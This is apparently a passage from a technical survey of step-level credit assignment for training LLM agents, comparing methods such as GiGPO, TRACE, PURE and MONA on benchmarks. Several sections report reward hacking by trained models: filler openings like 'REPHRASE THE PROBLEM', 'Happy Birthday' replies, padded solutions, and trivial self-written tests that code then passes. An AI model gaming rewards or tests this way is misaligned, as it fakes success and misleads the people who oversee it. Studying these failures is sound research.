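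## How do other ways of assigning credit compare, including the final reward alone?

There are several alternatives to step-level DPO and log-ratio scores. Some methods train a critic to predict values, and others compare actions that different runs took in the same situation. Others judge an agent's actions again once the outcome is known, or score them by whether they made the right answer easier to predict. The baseline for all of these is GRPO, which gives every step in a run the same credit.

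### Critics that value whole turns

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, split the learning problem into two levels. At the upper level, a whole turn counts as one action, and a critic learns two quantities from these targets:

target for Q(h, a) = r + γ V(h′)

target for V(h) = average of Q(h, a) over actions that the current agent samples

where h′ is the history after the next observation. At the lower level, the agent learns to write the turn, and every token in it receives the turn's advantage, Q − V.

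Like AgentPRM, ArCHer uses temporal-difference learning, but its critic keeps learning while the agent trains. ArCHer can also reuse old runs, which PPO has to discard because they show what an earlier version of the agent achieved. From an old run, ArCHer takes only what the environment did after an action, and the current agent chooses the next action, so the estimate still describes the current agent. This works only if the critic's estimates are accurate for the new actions, which may not appear in any run. ArCHer therefore trains two copies of the critic and uses the lower of their two estimates.

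The best-known result comes from Twenty Questions, where the agent has to find one of 157 words and loses a point for every question that doesn't end the game. ArCHer reached an average score of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. That score is only three points better than the −20 an agent gets if it never finds the word. The agent in these tests was GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters. On a ten-word version of the game, a 7-billion-parameter model learned faster than GPT-2 did.

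*Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) stores Q-values in token probabilities, so it needs no separate critic. It keeps the usual next-token loss but weights each token by an estimate of the reward that follows. A token's learned probability becomes a conservative estimate of its Q-value. Training can start from a pretrained model's probabilities, whereas a critic usually needs a new, untrained output layer. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the rewards must also fit that range.

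### Valuing turns and tokens together

ArCHer gives all the tokens in a turn equal credit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic with two outputs, a value before each turn and a value before each token. The credit for a token is

turn advantage + α × (token advantage − average token advantage in that turn)

Suppose a turn has an advantage of +0.2 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. With α = 1, the tokens receive 0.4, 0 and 0.2. Their average is still 0.2, so the token values only redistribute credit within the turn.

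VETTA combines a critic for turns with a critic for tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 95.5% success on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop, only about a point above the better single critic on each benchmark (94.3% for turns alone on ALFWorld and 74.8% for tokens alone on WebShop). The gains were larger with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where VETTA scored 91.9% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, around six points above the strongest alternative on each.

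Subtracting the average seems to help. On WebShop, the smaller model reached 72.8% with the subtraction and 55.0% without it. This comparison calls for caution, because the result for turn credit alone also varied, from 59.8% when the critic learned both values to 68.0% when it learned only the turn value. Each figure comes from a single trained agent, so differences of several points may partly reflect chance.

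VETTA's most useful result may be how little computation its critic needs. The critic keeps only the first two of the original model's 28 layers. This cut its computing time by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and success was higher than with all 28. One of the main reasons researchers abandoned critics was that they were about as large as the agent, and these experiments suggest that critics can be much smaller.

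### Comparing actions from the same state

GiGPO, from Feng and colleagues, doesn't use a critic. Like GRPO, it runs the same task several times. It then groups the actions taken from each environment state that occurs more than once. Each action's step credit is the discounted reward that followed it minus the group's average, and GiGPO adds this to the usual GRPO credit.

Take two shopping runs that reach the same page of search results. In one, the agent opens item 2, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens item 1 and buys it. In the other, the agent clicks "next page" and never finds the product. With a discount of 0.95 per step and no division by the standard deviation, the step credits are:

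| Action on the results page | What followed | Discounted reward | Step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open item 2 | Back, item 1, purchase | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Open item 1 | Purchase | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Next page | Failure | 0 | −0.60 |

The credits are in the right order, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit. The two clicks in the successful run get different credit only because of the discount, and without it both would get +0.33. More runs would help, because in some of them the agent would open item 2 and buy it, lowering the average credit for that click.

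GiGPO also treats the agent's two visits to the results page as the same state, which assumes that the page contains everything relevant. But on the second visit the agent already knew that item 2 was wrong, so it was in a better position than an agent seeing the page for the first time.

In Feng and colleagues' own tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised success on ALFWorld from GRPO's 77.6% to 90.8%, and on WebShop from 66.1% to 72.8%, or 75.2% without dividing by the standard deviation. These are averages over three seeds, and the ALFWorld gain is well outside the spread. The extra calculations took about half a second in a training iteration of six minutes. (The paper gives this as less than 0.002% of the time, but its own timings imply about 0.15%.)

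### What happens when no state repeats

If a state occurs only once, the action taken there is the only one in its group, so its reward equals the group average and its step credit is zero. GiGPO therefore reduces to GRPO in a task where no state repeats, except at the starting state, which all runs share. The step credit there largely duplicates the credit for the whole run.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, found that 30–36% of steps on ALFWorld had no match. ALFWorld is a favourable case for matching because it describes the same closed drawer in the same words each time, whereas a coding agent's files or a researcher's open browser pages will rarely be identical in two runs. Feng and colleagues also found that late in training, most groups on ALFWorld contained six to eight actions, about one from each of the eight runs. But even a large group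 offers little to compare if all the runs do the same thing.

Fang and colleagues replace exact matches with similarity in a method called ProxMO. It measures how many words two states share, giving more weight to rare words, and calculates

weight of run j = exp(similarity / 0.1), divided by the sum over all runs

step credit = own discounted reward − weighted average of the runs' discounted rewards

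As the paper defines it, the average includes the run itself, with a similarity of 1. If the only other run has a similarity of 0.9, it gets 27% of the weight, and the step credit is 27% of the difference in rewards. If there are seven other runs, all with a similarity of 0.5, they get 4.5% of the weight between them. An unusual state still gets almost no step credit, although the cutoff is now gradual. Word overlap can also mislead, because two product pages may differ only in the price or in whether the item is in stock. The formula also compares only steps with the same number, so if an agent reaches the same shelf one step later, the two states aren't matched, as they would be in GiGPO.

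With the 7-billion-parameter model, ProxMO reached 94.5% on ALFWorld and 76.5% on WebShop, compared with 89.5% and 74.8% for Fang and colleagues' version of GiGPO. ProxMO also gives successes more weight on hard tasks and failures less weight on easy ones. Fang and colleagues report that removing this adjustment lowered success in every category of ALFWorld task. But with their settings, the adjustment changes the credit by at most 2.3%, which is surprisingly small for such a consistent effect, so some of the reported differences may be noise.

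### Judging an action after the outcome

Once a run has succeeded, one can ask whether knowing this makes an earlier action look more likely. In the two-query example, the agent picks query A half the time, but three quarters of its successful runs go through A. The hindsight ratio is

ρ = P(action | history, success) / P(action | history)

which is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for A and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for B. With a reward of 1 or 0, ρ equals Q/V, so it identifies the better query. AgentOPSD's log-probability gap has the same form, with a written skill in place of the known outcome.

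*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio in a method called HCAPO. The agent's own model receives the successful outcome in its prompt and calculates how probable each recorded action is given that outcome. HCAPO multiplies the run's discounted reward by the resulting ratio, normalises the product across the group and adds it to the GRPO credit. If this adjustment would lower a step's credit in a successful run, HCAPO sets the adjustment to zero.

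HCAPO divides an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the run, whereas the ratio in the theory divides it by the action's own probability without hindsight. A routine click that the model assigns a probability near 1, with or without hindsight, should have a ratio of 1, but HCAPO gives it a higher ratio if the other actions have lower probabilities. A language model can calculate the probability without hindsight for any particular text, and GRPO training already does, although Tan and colleagues describe it as intractable because there are so many possible actions. It is harder to account for the many wordings that can express the same action.

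The method also can't distinguish useful steps from mistakes in a failed run, because a reward of 0 remains 0 whatever the ratio.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop. Spreading credit to neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%. On WebShop, runs shortened to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, and the hindsight calculation took only 8.3% of the training time. These results are good but don't establish an advantage over GiGPO. Tan and colleagues copied their baselines from earlier papers and included only the version of GiGPO that scored 72.8% on WebShop, not the one that scored 75.2%, which is higher than HCAPO's score.

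### Measuring progress towards a known answer

In a research task, a useful document should make the right answer easier to predict. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, turn this into step credit. They keep a frozen copy of the agent from before training. After each tool call, this copy calculates the average log-probability of the right answer's tokens, given everything the agent has read so far. With d as the negative of this average plus 0.1, the credit for a step is

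log (d before the step / d after the step)

Because of the logarithm, credit depends on relative progress. Reducing d from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. Over a run, these credits add up to log(d at the start / d at the end), so repeating a search that finds nothing new adds no credit.

A search may reveal little until the agent opens one of the links it returns. TRACE therefore averages the credit for each step with the credits for the next two, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Suppose a search lowers d from 4.0 to 3.8, the page that the agent opens next lowers it to 1.0, and a final search changes nothing. Averaging changes the three credits from 0.05, 1.34 and 0 to 0.46, 0.74 and 0, so the first search gets some of the credit for the page it led to. TRACE also adds some of the final outcome's credit to the last few steps, then combines the total with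 the GRPO credit at a weight of 0.2.

These credits resemble potential-based shaping but don't meet its conditions, because the potential is not zero at the end of the run and the averaging breaks the exact cancellation. They also aren't true advantages, which average to zero under the agent's own policy. Reading documents tends to make the answer more predictable, so most useful activity earns some positive credit. This may help explain why TRACE's runs grew longer sooner than GRPO's during training.

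Tao and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on artificial research questions. They tested them on BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed collection of documents, and on three benchmarks that use the live web. The figures are percentages correct:

| Training | 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B, average of all four | 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B, average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
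| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

TRACE beat GRPO on every benchmark with both models. GiGPO averaged lower than GRPO, although the two should score about the same if states rarely repeat. The discount factor may have hurt GiGPO. If Tao and colleagues used the usual 0.95, a success 40 steps later counts for only 0.13 of its full value, which favours short searches.

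TRACE's gain depends on its settings. Looking too many steps ahead lowered the smaller model's BrowseComp-Plus score to 28.9%, slightly below GRPO's, and giving the step credit too much weight lowered it to 31.1%. TRACE also needs a short answer known in advance. Many different patches can fix the same bug, so the probability of one reference patch may be a poor measure of a coding agent's progress.

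### How far the final reward goes by itself

In the same table, most of the improvement comes from GRPO, which uses only the final reward. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's BrowseComp-Plus score by 22.8 points, and TRACE added another 5.6. GRPO therefore accounts for about 80% of the total gain, and about 82% with the larger model. In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 14.8% of the time. Measured from that baseline, GRPO achieved roughly 83% of GiGPO's gain.

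Tao and colleagues also list results for other research agents. The strongest, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, has 30 billion parameters and averaged 58.4% on the four benchmarks, 20 points more than TRACE. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), its reinforcement learning used a form of GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It also had extra pretraining and fine-tuning that TRACE's agents did not, so the comparison isn't a fair test of credit assignment. It does show that an agent can perform very well without step rewards, and that data and earlier training can matter much more.

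Earlier evidence from mathematics favoured judging each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models on how well each chose the best of 500 solutions. Models trained on step labels clearly beat those trained on whole-solution labels, whatever the amount of data. Part of the gap came from solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The models trained on whole-solution labels improved noticeably when the labels came from a large process reward model rather than a check of the final answer, but they still did worse than those trained on step labels. The experiment tested how well the models choose among finished solutions, not how well they train an agent.

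DeepSeek had less success when it used step scores for training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a reasoning model mainly with rewards for correct final answers, and lists process reward models and tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether an intermediate step was correct. Using a learned process reward model also led to reward hacking, where the model being trained exploits errors in the scores. Tree search worked poorly because text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and because a good value model was hard to train. DeepSeek adds that its failures don't show that these approaches can't work. Defining a step is less of a problem for agents, because their turns provide natural boundaries.

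### Does outcome data contain enough information?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from total rewards need not require vastly more data than learning from a reward for every step. They start with n runs of H steps each, for which only the total reward is known. They then choose the step rewards whose sums best match these totals. For any policy, the error in its estimated performance is at most a constant times

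H^(3/2) × √( C × log(M/δ) / n )

M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy visits a pair to how often the policy that produced the data does.

Surprisingly, C refers to single steps. Suppose the data come from an agent that picks each of two actions half the time at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always picks the first. The new policy's run is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely under that policy as in the data. But if earlier choices don't affect which state comes next, C is only 2. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals would depend on the larger number.

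This helps little with language-model agents if the state is the agent's complete history, because the last step then identifies the whole run and C is again about a million in this example. The theorem gives a much better guarantee only when different histories lead to the same state, or when a shorter description of the history is enough. Because of the factor H^(3/2), runs that are four times as long also need up to 64 times as many examples for the same guarantee, with C unchanged.

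The theorem also doesn't justify giving every step equal credit. Jia and colleagues' algorithm learns a separate reward for each step, which is itself a kind of credit assignment, and they show that the totals contain enough information to do this. The step rewards in the theorem are the task's actual rewards, not judgements of how good each step was. In WebShop, every reward before the purchase is zero, so recording the step rewards would add no information beyond the final score.

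They also show that when a verifier or rollouts are available, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. Using Q-values as rewards, by contrast, can lead to a worse policy, because an agent that receives the Q-value at every step can increase its total reward by staying in promising states.

### What multi-turn training improves

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested whether outcome rewards improve an agent's individual decisions. They put versions of a 4-billion-parameter model from before and after GRPO training in the same intermediate states and sampled 16 actions from each. In the frozen-lake game they could calculate the exact value of every move, and in a multi-turn programming task they ran unit tests on the code from each step.

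The trained model chose a better action than the untrained model in only 42.8% of the states in the game and 46.8% in the programming task, and its average action was slightly worse. But after the researchers inserted a wrong action and let each model continue, the trained model chose the better next action in about two thirds of cases. It then succeeded 51.3% of the time in the game, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model, and 38.5% of the time in programming, compared with 22.9%.

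GRPO had therefore mainly taught the model to recover from errors and keep going, which takes extra turns. When Zhu and colleagues cut the turn limit to a quarter, the trained model solved fewer of the programming tasks within eight attempts than the untrained model did (29.2% versus 34.0%). With the full ten turns, the trained model solved more (59.0% versus 48.3%).

The programming result is limited because unit tests measure the code's current quality, not how useful the step will be later. An incomplete attempt that exposes a bug may be a sensible step and still score low. The values in the frozen-lake game avoid this problem because they take later moves into account, but they assume perfect play afterwards, which the agent doesn't achieve.

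Step-level credit helped in some cases. With a quarter of the usual turns, GiGPO solved 38.4% of the frozen-lake games, compared with 28.7% for GRPO. On a benchmark of tool calls, the two were almost equal, at 3.4% and 2.5%. Zhu and colleagues then tried a simpler remedy called BudgetMix, which keeps the same rewards but varies the turn limit during training and tells the agent how many turns remain. With a tight limit, the agent can't rely on correcting its mistakes later. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within eight attempts, averaged over four benchmarks and four turn limits:

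| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 39.9 |
| GRPO | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GiGPO | 40.9 | 42.0 |
| PPO, with a learned critic | 40.3 | 46.4 |
| GRPO with BudgetMix | 44.3 | 50.6 |

Varying the turn limit during training helped more than changing the method of credit assignment. The comparison somewhat favours BudgetMix, since three of the four test limits were shorter than the one the other agents trained with. At the full limit, BudgetMix gained only about one point on average. GiGPO beat GRPO with the smaller model but did worse than GRPO with the larger one, so these results don't show a general benefit from comparing repeated states.

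### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

WebShop results from different papers don't reliably show which method is best, because the same baseline's success rate varies widely between papers. GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model succeeds 66.1% of the time in Feng and colleagues' paper, 67.2% in Fang and colleagues', 72.6% in the AgentOPSD paper and 80.1% in the iStar paper. This 14-point range is larger than most of the gains reported for new methods. HCAPO's 73.8%, for example, is below the GRPO baseline in the iStar paper but clearly above the GRPO result it was compared with. Even before training, the model's success rate was 7.8% in Feng and colleagues' tests and 21.5% in iStar's, so the experiments differed before any credit assignment method was applied.

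Which method performs best can also depend on the reward. When Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, GiGPO beat GRPO by 63.8% to 28.7% with a sparse reward but lost by 47.7% to 60.9% with a denser one. On WebShop, their agents earned a positive reward only for a perfect purchase.

Margins of error don't always measure the same thing. Chen and colleagues tested one trained agent three times, so their margins leave out variation between training runs. For GRPO and GiGPO on ALFWorld and WebShop, they copied results from Feng and colleagues, whose margins come from three random seeds for each method. VETTA's α also differs between WebShop, ScienceWorld and the other two benchmarks, while many baselines keep their standard settings.

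Comparisons are more informative when one team trains every method under the same conditions. Such comparisons give good support for GiGPO on ALFWorld, where states often repeat, but it did worse than GRPO on Tao and colleagues' web research tasks and in Zhu and colleagues' tests with the larger model. TRACE has good support on research questions with short answers, although each of its results comes from a single training run.

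## When do step scores mislead, and can an agent learn to exploit them?

Saying that a step helped means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Some step scores support that comparison much better than others. Scores can also depend on which agent finishes the task or on how an action is worded. A score that ranks actions well may stop doing so once an agent trains to raise it.

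### What data can establish about a step

Zhang defines the effect of an action a, compared with an alternative a′, as

Δ = average of (R after a − R after a′)

with both actions starting from the same state. The number depends on how one picks the alternative, who continues the task, when the run stops and how one calculates the reward. If the alternative is another draw from the agent's own policy and the agent itself continues, Δ is the advantage. If the alternative is to do nothing, the same action will usually get a different score, and both scores can be right.

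Zhang proves that restoring the state and trying both actions gives an unbiased measurement of Δ, provided that the restored state is complete and everything after the two actions follows the same rules. The model itself may not return to exactly the same state when it rereads the text of a history. Zhang therefore recommends repeating supposedly identical continuations and measuring how much their results differ.

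Without restored states, a log may not determine even whether an action helped or harmed. The first section illustrated Zhang's proof of this with a shop sign that the log omits. The agent always follows the sign and always finds the product, but two different shops could produce that log:

| Sign points | Agent goes | Reward in shop 1 | Reward in shop 2 | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 | 1 | Yes |
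| Left | Right | 0 | 1 | No |
| Right | Left | 1 | 0 | No |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In shop 1, going left always succeeds and going right succeeds half the time, so the effect of going left is +0.5. In shop 2, the effect is −0.5. The logged rows are the same for both shops, so logging more runs wouldn't tell the shops apart. A single rerun would, if it returned the agent to a day when the sign points right and sent it left to see whether it finds the product.

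Because WebShop can return to any earlier page, its rollout labels meet the conditions for measuring Δ, though they are noisy. Critics, judges and log-ratio scores don't measure Δ directly, and Zhang classes them as proxies unless someone has calibrated them against a suitable measurement. Oh and colleagues, for example, used log-ratio scores to locate faulty steps, but checked the scores against annotators' opinions rather than reruns. Only 10 of the 42 papers Zhang audited in full proposed a method that deals with information missing from the log.

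### Scores depend on who continues the task

Even an exact Q can mislead, because it depends on which agent finishes the task. Suppose a coding agent can either patch one function or rewrite a whole module. Its patches succeed 50% of the time and its rewrites 20%, though an expert's rewrites would succeed 90% of the time. If the agent picks each option half the time, V is 0.35 and the rewrite has an advantage of −0.15. For an expert that also picks each option half the time and has the same success rate on patches, V is 0.70 and the rewrite's advantage is +0.20.

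Both numbers are correct, and the weaker agent is right to avoid the rewrite for now. But training on its own scores makes it attempt fewer rewrites, so it gets less practice at the better approach. A related problem arises when a scorer built from one agent's rollouts is used with another agent. Zhai and colleagues trained their scorer on rollouts from Phi-3-mini, so it may undervalue moves that only GPT-4-turbo could have followed up.

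Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure a step's progress under a separate policy, which they call the *prover*. In their work on mathematics problems, the credit for a step is

Q_π(h, a) + α A_μ(h, a)

where π is the model in training, μ is the prover and α is a weight. The second term is the change in the prover's chance of success. Using the trained model's own advantage there would leave the average direction of the update unchanged, because policy-gradient training already weights actions by that advantage. (Better estimates of it can still reduce noise, which is how VinePPO helps.)

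The best prover is not the strongest one. A prover that can solve the problem from anywhere gives every step an advantage near zero, and so does one that always fails. For small updates and exact values, Setlur and colleagues prove that the improvement is at least roughly proportional to

variance of A_μ + average of A_μ × A_π

with both terms taken over the actions that the trained model would try. The first term is large when the prover separates good actions from bad ones. The second becomes negative when the prover and the model disagree about which are which. (The paper's appendix flips the sign of this term in its last lines, which contradicts both the preceding line and the explanation in the text.)

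A convenient prover is the model itself, given K attempts and scored on the best one. If the model succeeds with probability Q after a step, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. On a hard problem where Q is 0.03 after one step and 0.01 after another, four attempts raise these probabilities to 0.11 and 0.04, so the gap grows almost fourfold. But for search queries A and B, where Q is 0.6 and 0.2, a prover with 32 attempts succeeds more than 99.9% of the time after either query, so its success rate barely differs between them.

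Experiments support this reasoning. In beam search with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. The 27-billion-parameter model gained more when the prover was the 9-billion-parameter model than when it was its own prover. Compared with reinforcement learning on outcome rewards alone, adding the prover's advantages raised accuracy by more than 7% and needed five to six times fewer samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover was best for training both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, even though both soon overtook it.

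These results all come from written mathematics, where a prover can take over at any line. A prover for an agent would also need a copy of the environment. A prover only partly solves the problem of the unfinished rewrite, because it must complete the rewrite more often than the agent can.

Setlur and colleagues also found that when they rewarded steps with the prover's Q instead of its advantage, the model learned to exploit the reward by opening every solution with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". If a prover solves a problem 90% of the time both before and after someone restates it, the restatement has a Q of 0.9 and an advantage of zero. A reward of 0.9 makes any step the model tries more likely, even one that achieves nothing. The constant 0.9 would cancel, and either reward would work, if the model could compare all possible actions at each point, but training samples only a few. In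 several runs the model settled on the useless opening and never recovered.

### Log-ratio scores and unfamiliar wording

Better labels don't guarantee good scores for actions outside the training data. The usual alternative to a log-ratio score is a score from a small extra output layer, as in QLASS, which turns the model's internal representation of the text into a number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both types of scorer from the same language models, with the same preference pairs and loss.

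In their simplest test, the prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, which were always preferred, and four that disagreed. Both types of scorer learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the scorers with a separate output still ranked every pair correctly, but the log-ratio scorers were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had led the log-ratio scorers to rank disagreement above agreement when the wording changed.

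This happens because a language model's probabilities for the next token must add up to 1. Making "yes" more likely takes probability away from "sure", although the two words mean the same. Razin and colleagues work this out for a model whose internal representations stay fixed. With a separate output, one training pair changes the score of a new response in proportion to

representation of the new response · (representation of the preferred one − representation of the rejected one)

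where the dot is an inner product, which is large when two representations point the same way. A paraphrase usually has a similar representation, so its score rises along with the preferred response's. The log-ratio's formula instead sums over pairs of tokens, one from each response, and multiplies each pair's contribution by a coefficient. This coefficient is positive when the tokens match. It can be negative when they differ, particularly if each would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

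Larger tests used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three training runs for each. The figures are the percentages of pairs that the scorers ranked correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Separate output | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
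| Mathematics | New examples from the same set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The log-ratio scorers did worse when the content was familiar but the wording was new. They did better when trained on chat and then applied to mathematics and code, which the theory doesn't explain. Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that a log-ratio scorer struggles because it must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. On a puzzle about finding a round trip through a network, log-ratio scorers ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but could not produce a single valid trip.

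Razin and colleagues scored complete responses, not an agent's steps, so the consequences for Q-value models are partly a guess. WebShop clicks should be safe because their wording is nearly fixed. But an agent can express the same decision in many ways in a search query, a shell command or the reasoning it writes before a click, so a Q-value model could favour the candidate whose phrasing resembles the training data over the one with the better decision. The problem isn't always severe, since Zhai and colleagues' scorer transferred from Phi-3-mini to other agents with different writing styles. SWEET-RL's log-probability critic also beat a numerical one, though it ranked replies from the same kind of agent that produced its training data. Training on several wordings of each action, as in Agentic-DPO, is an obvious remedy, but Razin and colleagues didn't test it.

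### Adding up step scores

Training an agent on step scores is riskier than using them only to choose among candidate actions. Choosing among candidates doesn't change how often the agent proposes actions that the scorer overrates. Training makes those actions more common with each update, which can lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek ran into this problem with its process reward model.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied how a process reward model causes it. Their reward model judged whether each step of a mathematical solution was correct, and they used it to train three Qwen2.5 models. Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward plus all later ones. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest reward from that step onward and gives no credit to steps after the worst one. A failed solution with four steps shows the difference, leaving out baselines:

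| Step | Reward | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a plan | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Describe it again | +0.6 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Make a calculation error | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Copy out the result | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards trains the model to plan more and calculate less, even though the solution failed. Each extra remark about the plan raises the sum, whereas adding remarks can't raise the minimum. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum that multiplies each reward r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/0.1), so nearly all the weight falls on the step with the lowest reward.

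With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, when the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model started to write long reasoning without solving anything. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, the model reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on final answers alone, and took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

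Using the minimum only delayed the reward hacking. Around training step 270, the reward model's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the same thing happened in every experiment that relied on the reward model alone. The model being trained had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it didn't penalize these replies for the missing solution. With an unsuitable baseline, the model learned instead to put its whole answer into one very long step.

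Adding correct final answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain came from one small competition set, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. The other two models also improved, by 2 and 3 points. All these scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show the damage from a later collapse.

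Checking final answers doesn't always prevent reward hacking either. In a run that doubled the weight on step rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the answer checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates.

If step scores were exact advantages, an agent could not raise its total score by padding a run with useless steps. When outcomes are deterministic, the advantages along a run sum to R − V(h₁), the run's reward minus the value at its start, so an extra remark that changes nothing leaves the total the same. A learned log-ratio score prevents padding only to the extent that it is accurate. iStar credits each action with only its own score, so it doesn't sum scores across the run. It also updates its scorer together with the agent, so a trick that leads to failed runs should gradually lose its reward.

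The minimum may also work less well for agents than for mathematics. One false line can ruin a proof, but an agent that clicks on the wrong product can go back. Under PURE's rule, the bad click would still determine the credit for every step before it, and the agent would get no credit for going back.

### What outcome rewards teach in a small planning task

Training on the final result has different weaknesses. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies them in a setting simple enough for proofs, where a plan is a path through a network of 100 nodes. A one-layer transformer receives a start and a target and writes the nodes in between. It first learns to imitate sample paths and then trains by reinforcement learning.

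With a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, a basic policy gradient trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts. This works better than further training on the original examples because the model finds new paths. But it also keeps raising the probability of the paths the model already produces most often. In the experiments, the model continued to lose variety after reaching 100% accuracy on the training tasks, until it produced only one path for each pair of nodes. Its accuracy on new pairs then declined. A KL penalty preserved variety but limited accuracy.

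Wang and colleagues also tried *Q-learning*, which trains the model's raw output for each move towards

reward for this move + highest output among the next moves

With only the outcome reward, accuracy fell almost to zero. The proof assumes that the model's output depends only on the current node and the target. If the model makes an illegal jump to a node, its next input does not record the jump, so the jump gets the same value as the best move from that node. For a given target, the values of all moves except the final one, whether legal or illegal, therefore converge to the same number.

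Subtracting 1 for each illegal move and adding 1 for reaching the target solved the problem. The outputs converged to 1 for legal moves that kept the target within reach and to 0 or −1 for all others. Accuracy on new pairs was clearly higher than with the policy gradient, and the model kept using a variety of paths. The same patterns appeared in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking coloured blocks.

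The failure comes from missing information, as in Zhang's example. A critic that could see the whole path would learn that an illegal jump had already made it invalid, so the result isn't a general argument against outcome rewards. The step rewards also relied on exact rules about the network, which a web agent doesn't have. The policy-gradient result is more worrying for agents, because if training strengthens whichever successful path a model already favours, it will also strengthen a shortcut that merely passes the final check.

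### Cutting off credit from later outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent such shortcuts by changing which rewards can influence a step. They distinguish single-step reward hacking from *multi-step* reward hacking, in which at least two steps are needed to get the reward and neither is enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with everything that follows. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on

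immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the step will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step makes sense. Later rewards never flow back, so training gives the agent no reason to set up a trick for a future step.

The researchers tested this in three environments. The first two use Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and have two steps each.

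In one experiment, an agent writes test cases for a programming task and then writes the code. A language model rewards the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the task they cover, and the code earns a reward for passing them. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1, but the code then earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones. Writing thorough tests is worth 1.6 in total and writing trivial tests is worth 2, so perfectly accurate credit assignment teaches the agent to write trivial tests. MONA leaves the later code reward out of the first step's score, so both sets of tests earn 1. In the experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning did lead to trivial tests and to code that failed a separate, better set of tests. MONA's agents earned less of the training reward but wrote better code.

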